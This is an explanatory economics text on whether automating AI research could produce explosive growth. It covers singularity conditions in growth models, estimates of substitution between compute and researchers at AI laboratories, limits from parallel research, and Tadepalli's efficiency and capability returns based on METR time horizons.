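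In a variation on the example, suppose the number of researchers is fixed and each 1% rise in the stock of ideas reduces the human share of research tasks by 0.3%. At σ = ½, this raises C by 0.6%. The flow of ideas then rises by 0.5% because researchers know more and by 0.6% because they are more effective, or 1.1% in total. The combined exponent on ideas is therefore 1.1. Because this is above one, growth accelerates to a singularity, even though people still do some research tasks at every date before it.

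If each 1% rise in ideas reduced the human share by only 0.2%, the combined exponent would be 0.9 and growth would fade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a similar condition for AI research, in which people become the limiting factor if better AI automates the remaining tasks too slowly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

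The outcome therefore depends on whether automation speeds up as technology improves. But when φ is negative, even this does not rescue growth, because fast automation makes capital scarce and further increases in C stop helping.

### When partial automation is enough

If σ equals one, an economy can reach a singularity while people still do a fixed share of the tasks. Each 1% increase in capital then raises research output by β%, no matter how much capital laboratories already have.

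To find the threshold, Aghion and colleagues let machines do part of the work in both goods production and research:

Y = A^η K^α L^(1−α) and Ȧ = A^φ K^β S^(1−β)

Here α is the automated share of tasks in goods production, and η (eta) is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1%. The population and the number of researchers are constant. The condition for a singularity is

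[η/(1−α)] × [β/(1−φ)] > 1

The first bracket is the percentage by which capital eventually rises if the stock of ideas rises by 1%. Capital rises because better ideas raise output and investment. The second bracket is the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises if research capital rises by 1%. If the product of the two brackets exceeds one, each round of feedback is larger than the one before. If it equals one, growth is exponential at a constant rate, and if it is below one, growth fades.

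With η = 1, the share of research tasks that machines must do has to exceed (1−φ)(1−α):

| φ | No automation of goods, α = 0 | α = 1/3 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 0 | Not possible | 67% | 10% |
| −2 | Not possible | Not possible | 30% |

At φ = −2, even full automation of research does not produce a singularity unless machines also do more than two thirds of goods production. As α approaches one, the first bracket grows without limit, so some automation of research is enough at any φ. In his 2023 review, Trammell points out that fully automating both goods and research therefore always produces a singularity, however quickly ideas get harder to find. He thinks this could have been the main result of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, which does not quite state it.

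The threshold is correct, but the original proof contained an error. Aghion and colleagues tried to show that the growth rate of ideas exceeds a positive power of A, as under full automation. Trammell found that the last step in their chain of inequalities was wrong and supplied a valid proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) gives a shorter proof, which Jones obtained from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

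The shorter proof replaces capital and ideas with two new variables, k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). If we ignore wear on capital, the equations become

k̇ = c₁a^p and ȧ = c₂k^q

where c₁ and c₂ are constants, p = η/(1−φ) and q = β/(1−α). The product pq equals the left side of the singularity condition. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that k^(q+1) eventually grows in proportion to a^(p+1). Substituting this into the second equation makes ȧ proportional to a raised to the power q(p+1)/(q+1). That power exceeds one exactly when pq exceeds one, and a then becomes infinite in finite time. Wear on capital only delays this, since it grows in proportion to k while the feedback eventually grows faster.

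For example, if α, β and φ are all ½ and η is one, then p = 2 and q = 1. Their product is 2, the power is 1.5, and growth is explosive with only half the tasks automated.

A singularity can depend on σ being exactly one. If σ is slightly below one, the people doing the remaining tasks eventually limit research, but that limit can be too distant to matter. If a laboratory spends half its budget on researchers and σ is 0.99, the ceiling formula implies that unlimited capital can raise research output by a factor of up to 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. Growth could accelerate for a very long time before the ceiling had much effect.

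When σ is above one, F approaches BK, so the economy eventually behaves as it would under full automation, even if automation has stopped. Aghion and colleagues see this as a reason to assume σ is below one, since otherwise capital accumulation alone would be enough to cause explosive growth. But that argument requires φ to be positive. If φ is −2, an economy with σ above one and automation only in research would settle at a growth rate of n/2. The absence of explosive growth so far is therefore evidence against σ and φ both being high, not against a high σ alone.

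### Slow tasks and natural laws

Even in a fully automated laboratory, machines may improve faster at some tasks than at others. Aghion and colleagues compare computers with power plants. Computing speed rose by a factor of about 10^11 between the Colossus machine of 1943 and the fastest supercomputer of 2016. Power plants became only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem, which limits how much of an engine's heat can become useful work, leaves little room for improvement. If computing and power generation are both essential and σ is below one, growth depends on the task that is hard to improve.

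This also applies to an AI system that improves itself. Aghion and colleagues consider a system whose cognitive ability becomes infinite in finite time. If production also needs physical tasks, economic output becomes infinite too only if greater intelligence keeps raising productivity at those tasks without reaching a fixed maximum.

A limit on efficiency does not necessarily limit quantity, though. In the equation Ȧ = A^φ K, research speeds up because the economy builds more machines, even though the machines never become more efficient. The economy could likewise build more power plants of the same design. The acceleration would stop only if some essential input could not be increased.

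Natural resources are the obvious candidate. Trammell and Korinek give a further reason to doubt that they will soon halt growth: people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But a 5,000-fold increase is only about 12 doublings, which would take about 280 years at 3% growth. In the full-automation example with φ = ½, they would take just under 100 years, so energy use that grew with output would match the sunlight reaching the surface shortly before the singularity.

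No physical quantity can become infinite, so the date of a singularity is not a credible forecast. Trammell replies in his review that endless exponential growth is presumably impossible too. The equations can still show when and how strongly growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

### Limits to parallel research

Elapsed time is harder to replace than energy. In the equation for full automation, twice as many machines always find ideas twice as fast. If λ is below one, doubling the machines less than doubles the speed of research, but that speed still has no upper limit. With λ = ½, a million times as much research input makes research a thousand times as fast.

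Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Trammell imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

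In AI research he identifies two obstacles. The first is that some computations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten each experiment. The second is that researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread out over promising directions.

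Trammell therefore adds an input he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets people or machines divide and coordinate research. It includes simulators that let engineers test many designs at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Research is limited by either this technology or the raw quantity of researchers and equipment, whichever is scarcer. He thinks raw inputs have usually been scarcer, but automation could increase them so quickly that parallelization technology becomes the limit.

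He distinguishes three outcomes. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

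Trammell and Korinek express the idea as a ceiling on the growth rate of technology at any given time. If the ceiling is fixed at 30% a year, no amount of capital can push growth above that, even when φ is high enough for a singularity in the standard model. If the ceiling instead starts at 30% and rises by 0.1% with each 1% improvement in technology, an economy that always grows at the ceiling would reach a singularity after 1/(0.1 × 0.3), or about 33 years. While the ceiling binds, adding machines or researchers doesn't speed up growth, because further progress has to wait for the next research steps to finish.

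The historical record does not show how important such ceilings are, because two different explanations for steady growth despite a rising number of researchers can produce the same r. Ideas may be getting harder to find, as semi-endogenous theory holds, or additional researchers may add almost nothing at any one time, so that λ is close to zero and φ is close to one.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a less extreme possibility, in which a growing population of AI researchers first takes on the work that is easiest to divide, so each further increase helps less. In that case, a λ estimated from past growth in human research would be too high for a much larger AI workforce.

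AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, but there would still be a limit. Identical copies also tend to share biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer possibilities than two people who think differently. AI could speed up research in other ways, for instance if each copy became better at choosing which experiments to run.

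Researchers could measure the effect by giving different-sized groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. Trammell suggests using the problem of making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. The fixed period would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling can rise.

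## Measured substitution between compute and researchers in AI laboratories

For AI research, K in the research function combines several uses of compute that affect research in different ways. An estimate of σ is therefore informative only if we know which use it covers.

### Three uses of compute

Laboratories use compute to run AI researchers, to run experiments and to train the final models they release. Inference compute, which runs finished models, supplies research labour when an AI researcher writes code or analyses results. Experimental compute tests ideas, mostly by training trial models, and is the capital that researchers work with.

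Compute can therefore replace researchers and limit them at the same time. A laboratory could run a million AI researchers on its inference chips and still have to wait for its experiments. This limit depends on the σ between research labour, whether human or AI, and experiments. The σ in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead applies to research tasks that people or AI can perform. The model leaves out experimental compute, which the paper mentions as a possible bottleneck.

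Final training runs use only a small part of a laboratory's research compute. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The estimate relies on press reports, and Epoch AI calls such figures quite uncertain.

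Little is known about how much compute laboratories use to run AI researchers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found no data on the share of research spending that goes to this compute. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company would use 5–10% of its compute to run AI systems for research and 35% for those systems' experiments.

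### Inferring σ from wages and chip prices

The first estimate of σ for leading AI laboratories comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu study OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory minimizes its costs, the CES function implies that

ln(K/S) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

Here K is research compute, S is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Whitfill and Wu give each laboratory its own constant, so lasting differences between laboratories do not affect the estimate of σ. They assume that AI did no research labour in these years, so their σ measures substitution between people and experiments.

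The data are patchy. Staff numbers come from the company database PitchBook and include people who do no research. DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts give reliable wage figures for some years. Whitfill and Wu fill the gaps with data from job advertisements and salary websites. They price compute at cloud rental rates, adjusted for the speed of the chips each laboratory probably had.

Research compute is the weakest variable. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply this ratio to all four laboratories in every year. The sample has 27 yearly observations, 11 of them from DeepMind.

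### How the same data give two elasticities

With raw compute as the input, σ is 2.58, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes. But a technique that helps a small model may fail in a large one. As a laboratory's largest model grows, its experiments may therefore have to grow too, and the same amount of compute pays for fewer of them. In a second specification, Whitfill and Wu replace compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at the scale of its frontier model, its largest and most advanced one. This number is proportional to K/T, where T is the compute used for training, and the equation becomes

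ln(K/S) = constant + σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T

Laboratories may also learn from much smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. As long as that factor stays the same over time, it changes only the constant.

The second specification gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more researchers would add nothing without more frontier-size experiments.

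| | Raw compute | Frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, clustered by firm | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error including uncertainty about the data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| σ using only data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| σ without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| σ for DeepMind alone | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| σ with a different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

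A hypothetical laboratory shows how one set of data can produce both results. Over ten years, its staff grows tenfold, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and its research compute and largest training run both grow 1,000-fold. Compute per employee therefore rises 100-fold while the relative price of compute falls tenfold. Since 100 is 10 squared, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.

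If we count frontier-size experiments instead, each one needs 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The laboratory runs as many as before with ten times the staff, so experiments per employee have fallen to a tenth. A 100-fold rise in the relative price has therefore reduced the relative quantity only tenfold, which implies an elasticity of substitution, σ, of ½.

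In both calculations, spending on research compute has risen tenfold relative to spending on staff. The results differ because the input became cheaper in the first calculation and more expensive in the second.

### How far to trust the estimates

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two results, because the main estimates are on opposite sides of one, and each is more than two standard errors away from it even with the larger standard errors. However, standard errors clustered by firm are unreliable with only four firms. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the 0.89 in the last row of the table is below one, so the inputs might be complements even with raw compute.

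They point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not change σ, yet it changes σ drastically. This favours the frontier specification, but only weakly, because an additional variable can make the estimate worse if both equations are wrong. Training compute is also on both sides of the second equation, because research compute is assumed to be a third of it, so the equation explains 98% of the variation partly by construction.

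That assumption also fixes the number of frontier-size experiments in every year. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's other research compute in 2024 was about nine times that of its final training runs, rather than a third. An error in this ratio doesn't affect the estimates if it is the same factor every year, but a changing ratio would bias both. If the invented laboratory's research compute had grown only 100-fold, so that it could run a tenth as many frontier-size experiments as before, both calculations would give a σ of one, because spending on compute and on staff would have grown by the same factor.

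Commenters on an early version questioned whether laboratories minimize costs, as the method requires. One commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its research 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as fast. If so, a cost-minimizing laboratory would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips. But in 2024 OpenAI reportedly spent more on research compute ($1 billion) than on salaries ($700 million). Fast hiring has costs beyond wages, and large buyers of chips get discounts, so wages and chip rental rates may not be the prices laboratories respond to.

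Another commenter noted that the public records behind the training data miss most of what laboratories do. Estimates based on these records imply that OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 cost only about $30 million. The omission does not bias σ, the elasticity of substitution, as long as the missing fraction is unrelated to relative prices.

Laboratories may also raise pay and buy more compute per person because their researchers have become better at using compute, which would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeat the analysis using only the wage differences that follow local pay for skilled workers. They get 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for frontier-size experiments, so this problem does not explain the gap either.

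### Earlier evidence from computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) found a σ near one in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, which examined 136 published results in image classification and object detection. For each result, they measured the improvement over earlier models, the training compute, and the authors' ability, which a neural network inferred from their publication records.

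The estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, come from projects with an unbalanced mix of the two. If σ is one, 1% more compute brings the same percentage gain however able the researchers are. If σ is below one, a project with a lot of compute and a weak team does worse than the separate effects of compute and ability would predict. The estimates clustered tightly around one and were slightly above it where there were the most data.

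The study benefits from compute that varied by more than four orders of magnitude. But its equation approximates the CES function near σ = 1, so it is a poor guide to values of σ far from one. The study also counts only the compute used in the final training run. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually do many trial runs first, and those are the experiments that could hold up AI researchers.

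No later estimate has settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether larger training runs require more experimental compute. People have therefore borrowed values from other industries, mainly Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing plants.

| Estimate | Inputs compared | σ |
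|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, first specification | Staff and research compute | 2.58 |
| Whitfill and Wu, second specification | Staff and frontier-size experiments | About 0 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Scientists and the compute of the final training run | About 1 |
| Oberfield and Raval | Workers and capital in manufacturing | 0.7 |
| Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones | Members of a research team | About 0.5 |

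### Whether manufacturing is a guide to AI research

If σ is 0.7, compute is fixed and spending on the two inputs is equal, unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only five- or sixfold. Tom Davidson gives seven reasons to doubt such calculations in the Forethought research note mentioned earlier.

Four of them apply to any borrowed estimate: the general difficulty of measuring σ, and the earlier points about the long run, large changes in the mix of inputs, and smarter or faster workers. All four make 0.7 less reliable, but only the evidence on the long run gives much reason to think the true value is higher.

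The other three are specific to AI. Forethought regards the ceilings implied by most economic estimates as implausibly low. Unlimited AI labour could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing runs early and optimise every layer of the software, while a washing machine factory has no comparable savings. Davidson therefore considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible. With equal spending shares, these ceilings correspond to a σ of about 0.77 and 0.83.

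This argument relies on Davidson's reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. The result also depends on the spending shares. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32-fold to about 7.6-fold, and thirtyfold progress would require a σ of at least 0.89.

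Forethought also argues that AI can improve in several ways, and that it is enough for one of them to avoid the compute limit. Laboratories might learn from small experiments, let AI generate better training data or improve the software that helps a model use tools. A possible reply is that the easier routes may soon be exhausted. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level code that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can improve at most twofold. If a model needs both this code and better designs, fast progress on the code speeds up overall progress only temporarily.

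The remaining argument is that research needs experiments, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, so the compute they need does not fall. Davidson replies that this objection implies past research should have slowed sharply. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If σ were near zero, a tenfold fall in their number would have reduced research output tenfold, no matter how many researchers laboratories hired. Yet Cunningham and colleagues describe past progress in algorithms as smooth and steady.

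This counts against a σ near zero, but the record has other possible explanations. Laboratories may have become better at learning from small runs, or leading ones may have kept enough compute for their own large experiments even as the world total fell behind. Some measured progress may also have depended on the growth of compute. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the initial training of models improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

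Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute would limit progress only at a late stage. He tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that better software will match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, without more hardware. He considers the difference between σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 small at first, but by the CES formula it is already considerable when labour increases 1,000-fold, which speeds up research about tenfold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1.

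### If better software also multiplies experiments

Whether σ matters at all depends on what better software makes more productive. Let A be the quality of AI software, E the compute used for experiments and R the compute that runs AI researchers. The laboratory gets no new chips, so E and R are fixed. If software that is twice as good runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips but leaves experiments as they are, then

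Ȧ = A^φ F(E, AR)

With σ below one, F can never exceed a ceiling set by E. Once F nears this ceiling, growth slows unless φ is above one, in which case human researchers alone would already have been enough to make growth accelerate. Moving chips from AI researchers to experiments would give the laboratory only a one-time increase in the ceiling. If each use started with half the chips, the ceiling could at most double.

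Now suppose that better software makes experiments cheaper by the same factor. This is plausible if most experiments are training runs, since an algorithm that needs half the compute to train a given model also halves the cost of testing that model. The equation becomes

Ȧ = A^φ F(AE, AR)

F has constant returns to scale, so multiplying both inputs by A multiplies the result by A:

Ȧ = A^(1+φ) F(E, R)

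F(E, R) is now a fixed number, so the equation has the same form as the one for full automation. When λ is one, the growth rate of software rises as software improves if φ is above zero, regardless of σ. When λ is below one, the exponent on A is φ + λ, which has to exceed one for the growth rate to rise.

The table shows the growth rate of software relative to its initial value, for φ = 0.8 and equal initial spending shares.

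| Software quality relative to the start | Only AI labour improves, σ = 0.5 | Only AI labour improves, σ = 0.83 | Experiments improve too, any σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 63,000 |

If σ is 0.83 and only AI labour improves, growth stays above its initial rate even after a millionfold improvement in software, although it eventually fades. If experiments also improve, growth keeps accelerating until it meets a limit not included in the equation.

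The second case fails if experiments have to match the frontier model in size. Better software then makes experiments and the frontier training run more effective by the same factor, so the number of frontier-size experiments, AE/AT, is still E/T. But a laboratory could stop enlarging its frontier model for a while and work on training models of the same ability with less compute. Each experiment would then need less compute, and the laboratory could later use the improved algorithms and its larger AI workforce to build more capable models. This works only if what it learns at the smaller scale also holds at the larger one.

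The truth may lie between these cases, because running AI researchers is inference while most experiments are training, and software may improve the two at different rates. Suppose a 1% improvement in software reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers by 1%, but reduces the compute needed for experiments by only m%, with m below one. If σ is below one, experiments are the scarce factor and F eventually grows in proportion to A^m, so growth accelerates only if φ + m exceeds one.

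The figures from Gundlach and colleagues give a rough idea of m. If the cost of small experiments fell by a factor of 1.5 each year and the cost of running AI researchers fell by a factor of 2.5, m would be about 0.44, and φ would have to exceed 0.56. Both figures describe training, at two different scales, so using 2.5 for the cost of running AI researchers is only a guess.

If software improves experiments, the estimate of 2.58 would also change. Had software become ten times better at the hypothetical laboratory, effective compute per employee would have risen 1,000-fold and its relative price would have fallen 100-fold, giving a σ of 1.5 instead of 2. Correcting for better software therefore brings the raw-compute estimate closer to one but cannot push it below one.

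### Evidence that could separate the cases

Laboratories could publish how much they spend each year on staff, experiments and research inference. If AI labour becomes cheaper while experiments do not, a rising share of spending on experiments would point to a σ below one. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for coding inference does not establish whether σ is above or below one, because the share could have risen from 0.1% to 10%, and the AI systems may have replaced people rather than experiments. The systems may also have become able to do new tasks, which would raise spending on them at any σ.

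A randomised trial would avoid the assumption that laboratories minimise costs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because this is expensive, they propose using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. λ could be calculated from the answer about doubling both.

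Trials would need large differences in inputs between teams, because σ is hard to estimate from a doubling of one input. With equal spending shares, increasing labour alone tenfold would make research 1.8 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 3.2 times if σ is 1 and 4.6 times if σ is 2.58.

Laboratories could test whether better software also improves experiments by repeating a fixed set of experiments with each new generation of training software and recording the compute required. They would also have to check how often findings from small runs hold at full scale. If the compute needed for a reliable finding fell as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, m would be close to one, and σ would matter little. If reliable findings kept requiring experiments that grow with the frontier model, m would be close to zero. In that case, with σ below one, the laboratory could sustain faster progress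 only by adding experimental compute.

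## Compute as the capital of AI research: two conditions for acceleration

An AI laboratory with a fixed number of researchers and chips could still do more research each year, because better software gets more work out of the same chips. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI models this case in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holding fixed the number of researchers, S, and the stock of chips used to run AI researchers, K. In this model, better AI raises research output by doing a larger share of research tasks (capability) and by doing more work per unit of compute on those tasks (efficiency).

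The basic idea production function adds up all research effort, so enough weak researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The function implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

### The two returns

Let A be the level of AI technology. Each 1% rise in A raises efficiency by ψ% and reduces the human share of research tasks, 1−β, by μ%. Efficiency multiplies B, so as β approaches one, effective compute, BK, grows in proportion to A^ψ. The earlier formula for C implies that effective researchers, CS, grow in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)).

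With σ below one, research output eventually grows only as fast as the slower of the two. If x is the smaller exponent, the flow of new technology becomes proportional to A^(φ+λx). The growth rate then rises as technology improves if φ + λx exceeds one. Dividing λ times each exponent by 1−φ gives a return for each factor:

r_E = λψ/(1−φ) and r_C = λμ/[(1−σ)(1−φ)]

The efficiency return, r_E, is the number of times effective compute doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The capability return, r_C, is the number of times CS doubles for the same doubling of input, where CS is the most research that people's remaining tasks would allow if AI labour were unlimited. If the smaller of the two returns is above one, growth accelerates to a singularity; if it equals one, growth settles at a constant rate; and if it is below one, growth fades.

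If r_C is smaller than r_E, human researchers are the scarce factor. The laboratory has plenty of AI labour but has to wait for people to finish the tasks that AI cannot do. If r_E is smaller, effective compute is the scarce factor. AI can do nearly every task, but the fixed stock of chips runs too few AI researchers to do them quickly.

In an earlier example, φ and σ were both ½, and each 1% improvement in technology reduced the human share by 0.3%. Growth accelerated because r_C was 1.2, but the example assumed plentiful effective capital. With a fixed stock of chips, growth accelerates only if ψ also exceeds 0.5. If ψ were 0.4, r_E would be 0.8 and growth would fade, however fast AI took over the remaining tasks.

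### Measuring efficiency returns

A has no natural unit, so ψ, μ and φ cannot be measured separately. Tadepalli avoids the problem with the long-run growth formula. When technology and research output both grow at constant rates, (1−φ)g_A equals λg_F. Efficiency grows at ψg_A, and dividing this by g_F gives λψ/(1−φ), which is r_E. The same steps for the human share give r_C:

r_E = growth of efficiency / growth of research output

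r_C = rate at which the human share shrinks / [(1−σ) × growth of research output]

AI did little of the research in the years the data cover, so staff growth can stand in for growth in research output. After late 2022, staff at leading laboratories grew at a continuous rate of about 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold each year.

To measure efficiency gains, the paper averages four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The last column shows the return each estimate would give by itself.

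| What became cheaper in compute | Growth of efficiency per year | Weight | r_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training language models, counting only improvements that help equally at every scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed accuracy | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |

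The weighted average is 0.92 a year, so r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The first estimate gets half the weight because it is the only one about inference compute, the kind in the model, but it covers a small set of open models over about a year and a half.

Whether r_E is above one depends on these weights. Equal weights would lower it to 0.92, while dropping the third estimate would raise it to 1.26.

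Even a return above one may produce little acceleration. If effective compute is the scarce factor and λ is one, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r_E − 1) times as long as the one before. With r_E at 1.07, each doubling takes about 4% less time than the last. At the upper end of the interval it takes a third less time, and at the lower end it takes 2.3 times as long.

### How task lengths give the automated share

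There is no public list of which AI research tasks AI can do, so the paper infers the automated share from models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on a set of software and research tasks.

The method assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The human share is then the share of working hours that people spend on tasks longer than the horizon. In METR's data, tasks of more than four hours account for 74% of the hours and tasks of more than eight hours for 37%. A model with an eight-hour horizon would therefore count as able to do 63% of AI research.

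To extend this to longer tasks, the paper assumes a Pareto tail, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. Better software accounts for an estimated 46% of that growth and larger training runs for the rest. Since the model holds chips fixed, only the software part counts, which is 0.89 a year.
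3. Multiplying by k gives the rate at which the human share shrinks, about 1.16 a year.
4. Dividing by 1−σ gives the growth rate of C, and dividing by the growth of research output gives r_C. With σ = 0.61, the result is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The value of σ comes from another model of AI automation, because nobody has estimated how readily AI labour replaces human labour across research tasks. This matters less than one might expect, since r_C would be about 1.35 even at σ = 0 with the other inputs unchanged.

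At a shrinkage rate of 1.16 a year, people lose 69% of their remaining tasks every year. The comparable estimate for US private business, described earlier, was about 1.7% a year. AI research may well be far easier to automate than the average industry, but a gap this large is a reason to examine the assumptions.

### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli combined the uncertainties by drawing 200,000 sets of inputs, with each input picked at random from its own range. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of draws, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. The efficiency return was the smaller of the two in 80% of draws, so effective compute is more likely than researchers to be the scarce factor. The median capability return was 2.01, below the main estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further down than up.

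The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that the author chose to span the published evidence. As the paper warns, it is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Different choices would change the share considerably. With the paper's method, the efficiency return exceeds one in 56% of draws. That figure would fall to about 42% with equal weights on the four efficiency estimates, and rise to about 69% without the third estimate.

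The range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02 a year, also understates the disagreement between its sources. It excludes one of the four estimates, 0.09. The method averages the uncertainty reported for each estimate but does not account for the differences between them.

The ranking of the inputs is more useful than the 49%. Knowing the true growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth accelerates in the model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Growth accelerated in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

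### The Pareto tail and time horizons

The value of k depends on very few tasks. Of the 96 tasks in the sample that people completed under timed conditions, only 15 took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4, whereas a true Pareto tail would give roughly the same k from any starting point.

The estimate of k is probably too high because the sample leaves out most long tasks. METR's set has 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, but the sample includes only the five that people completed under timed conditions. A study of software developers gives an even higher k of 1.87, but its organisers asked for tasks of at most two hours. With k = 1.31, less than 4% of AI research would consist of tasks longer than a 40-hour week. That is plausible if projects can be split into short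 tasks, but not if someone has to keep a whole project in mind for months. The capability return would fall below one if k were less than about 0.38.

A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Choosing the next experiment may take a researcher ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a day of programming. A single time horizon therefore can't describe AI's ability across different tasks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

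METR's tasks are tidier than real research, with automatic scoring, a clear scope and little background to learn. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for automation. The choice of standard would not matter if horizons at every success rate grew equally fast, and METR has found the same doubling time at 80% as at 50%. But some research tasks may need far higher reliability, where the trend is unknown.

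### Adding experiments

The model leaves out experimental compute, which would add a third return. If each 1% improvement in technology reduces the compute needed per experiment by m%, this return is λm/(1−φ). The smallest of the three returns would then determine whether growth accelerates.

Experiments also affect the measurement of r_E, because they are part of the research input behind past progress. Compute for experiments has grown faster than staff, so counting both raises the growth of research input from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year and lowers r_E to 0.80. Tadepalli uses 1.15 only as the upper end of a range, since the model is about AI labour rather than experiments.

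### Published returns to research in software

Other researchers have estimated the return to research, r, for software as a whole. If AI did all the research using a fixed stock of chips, and software improved everything that research needs, growth would accelerate when r is above one.

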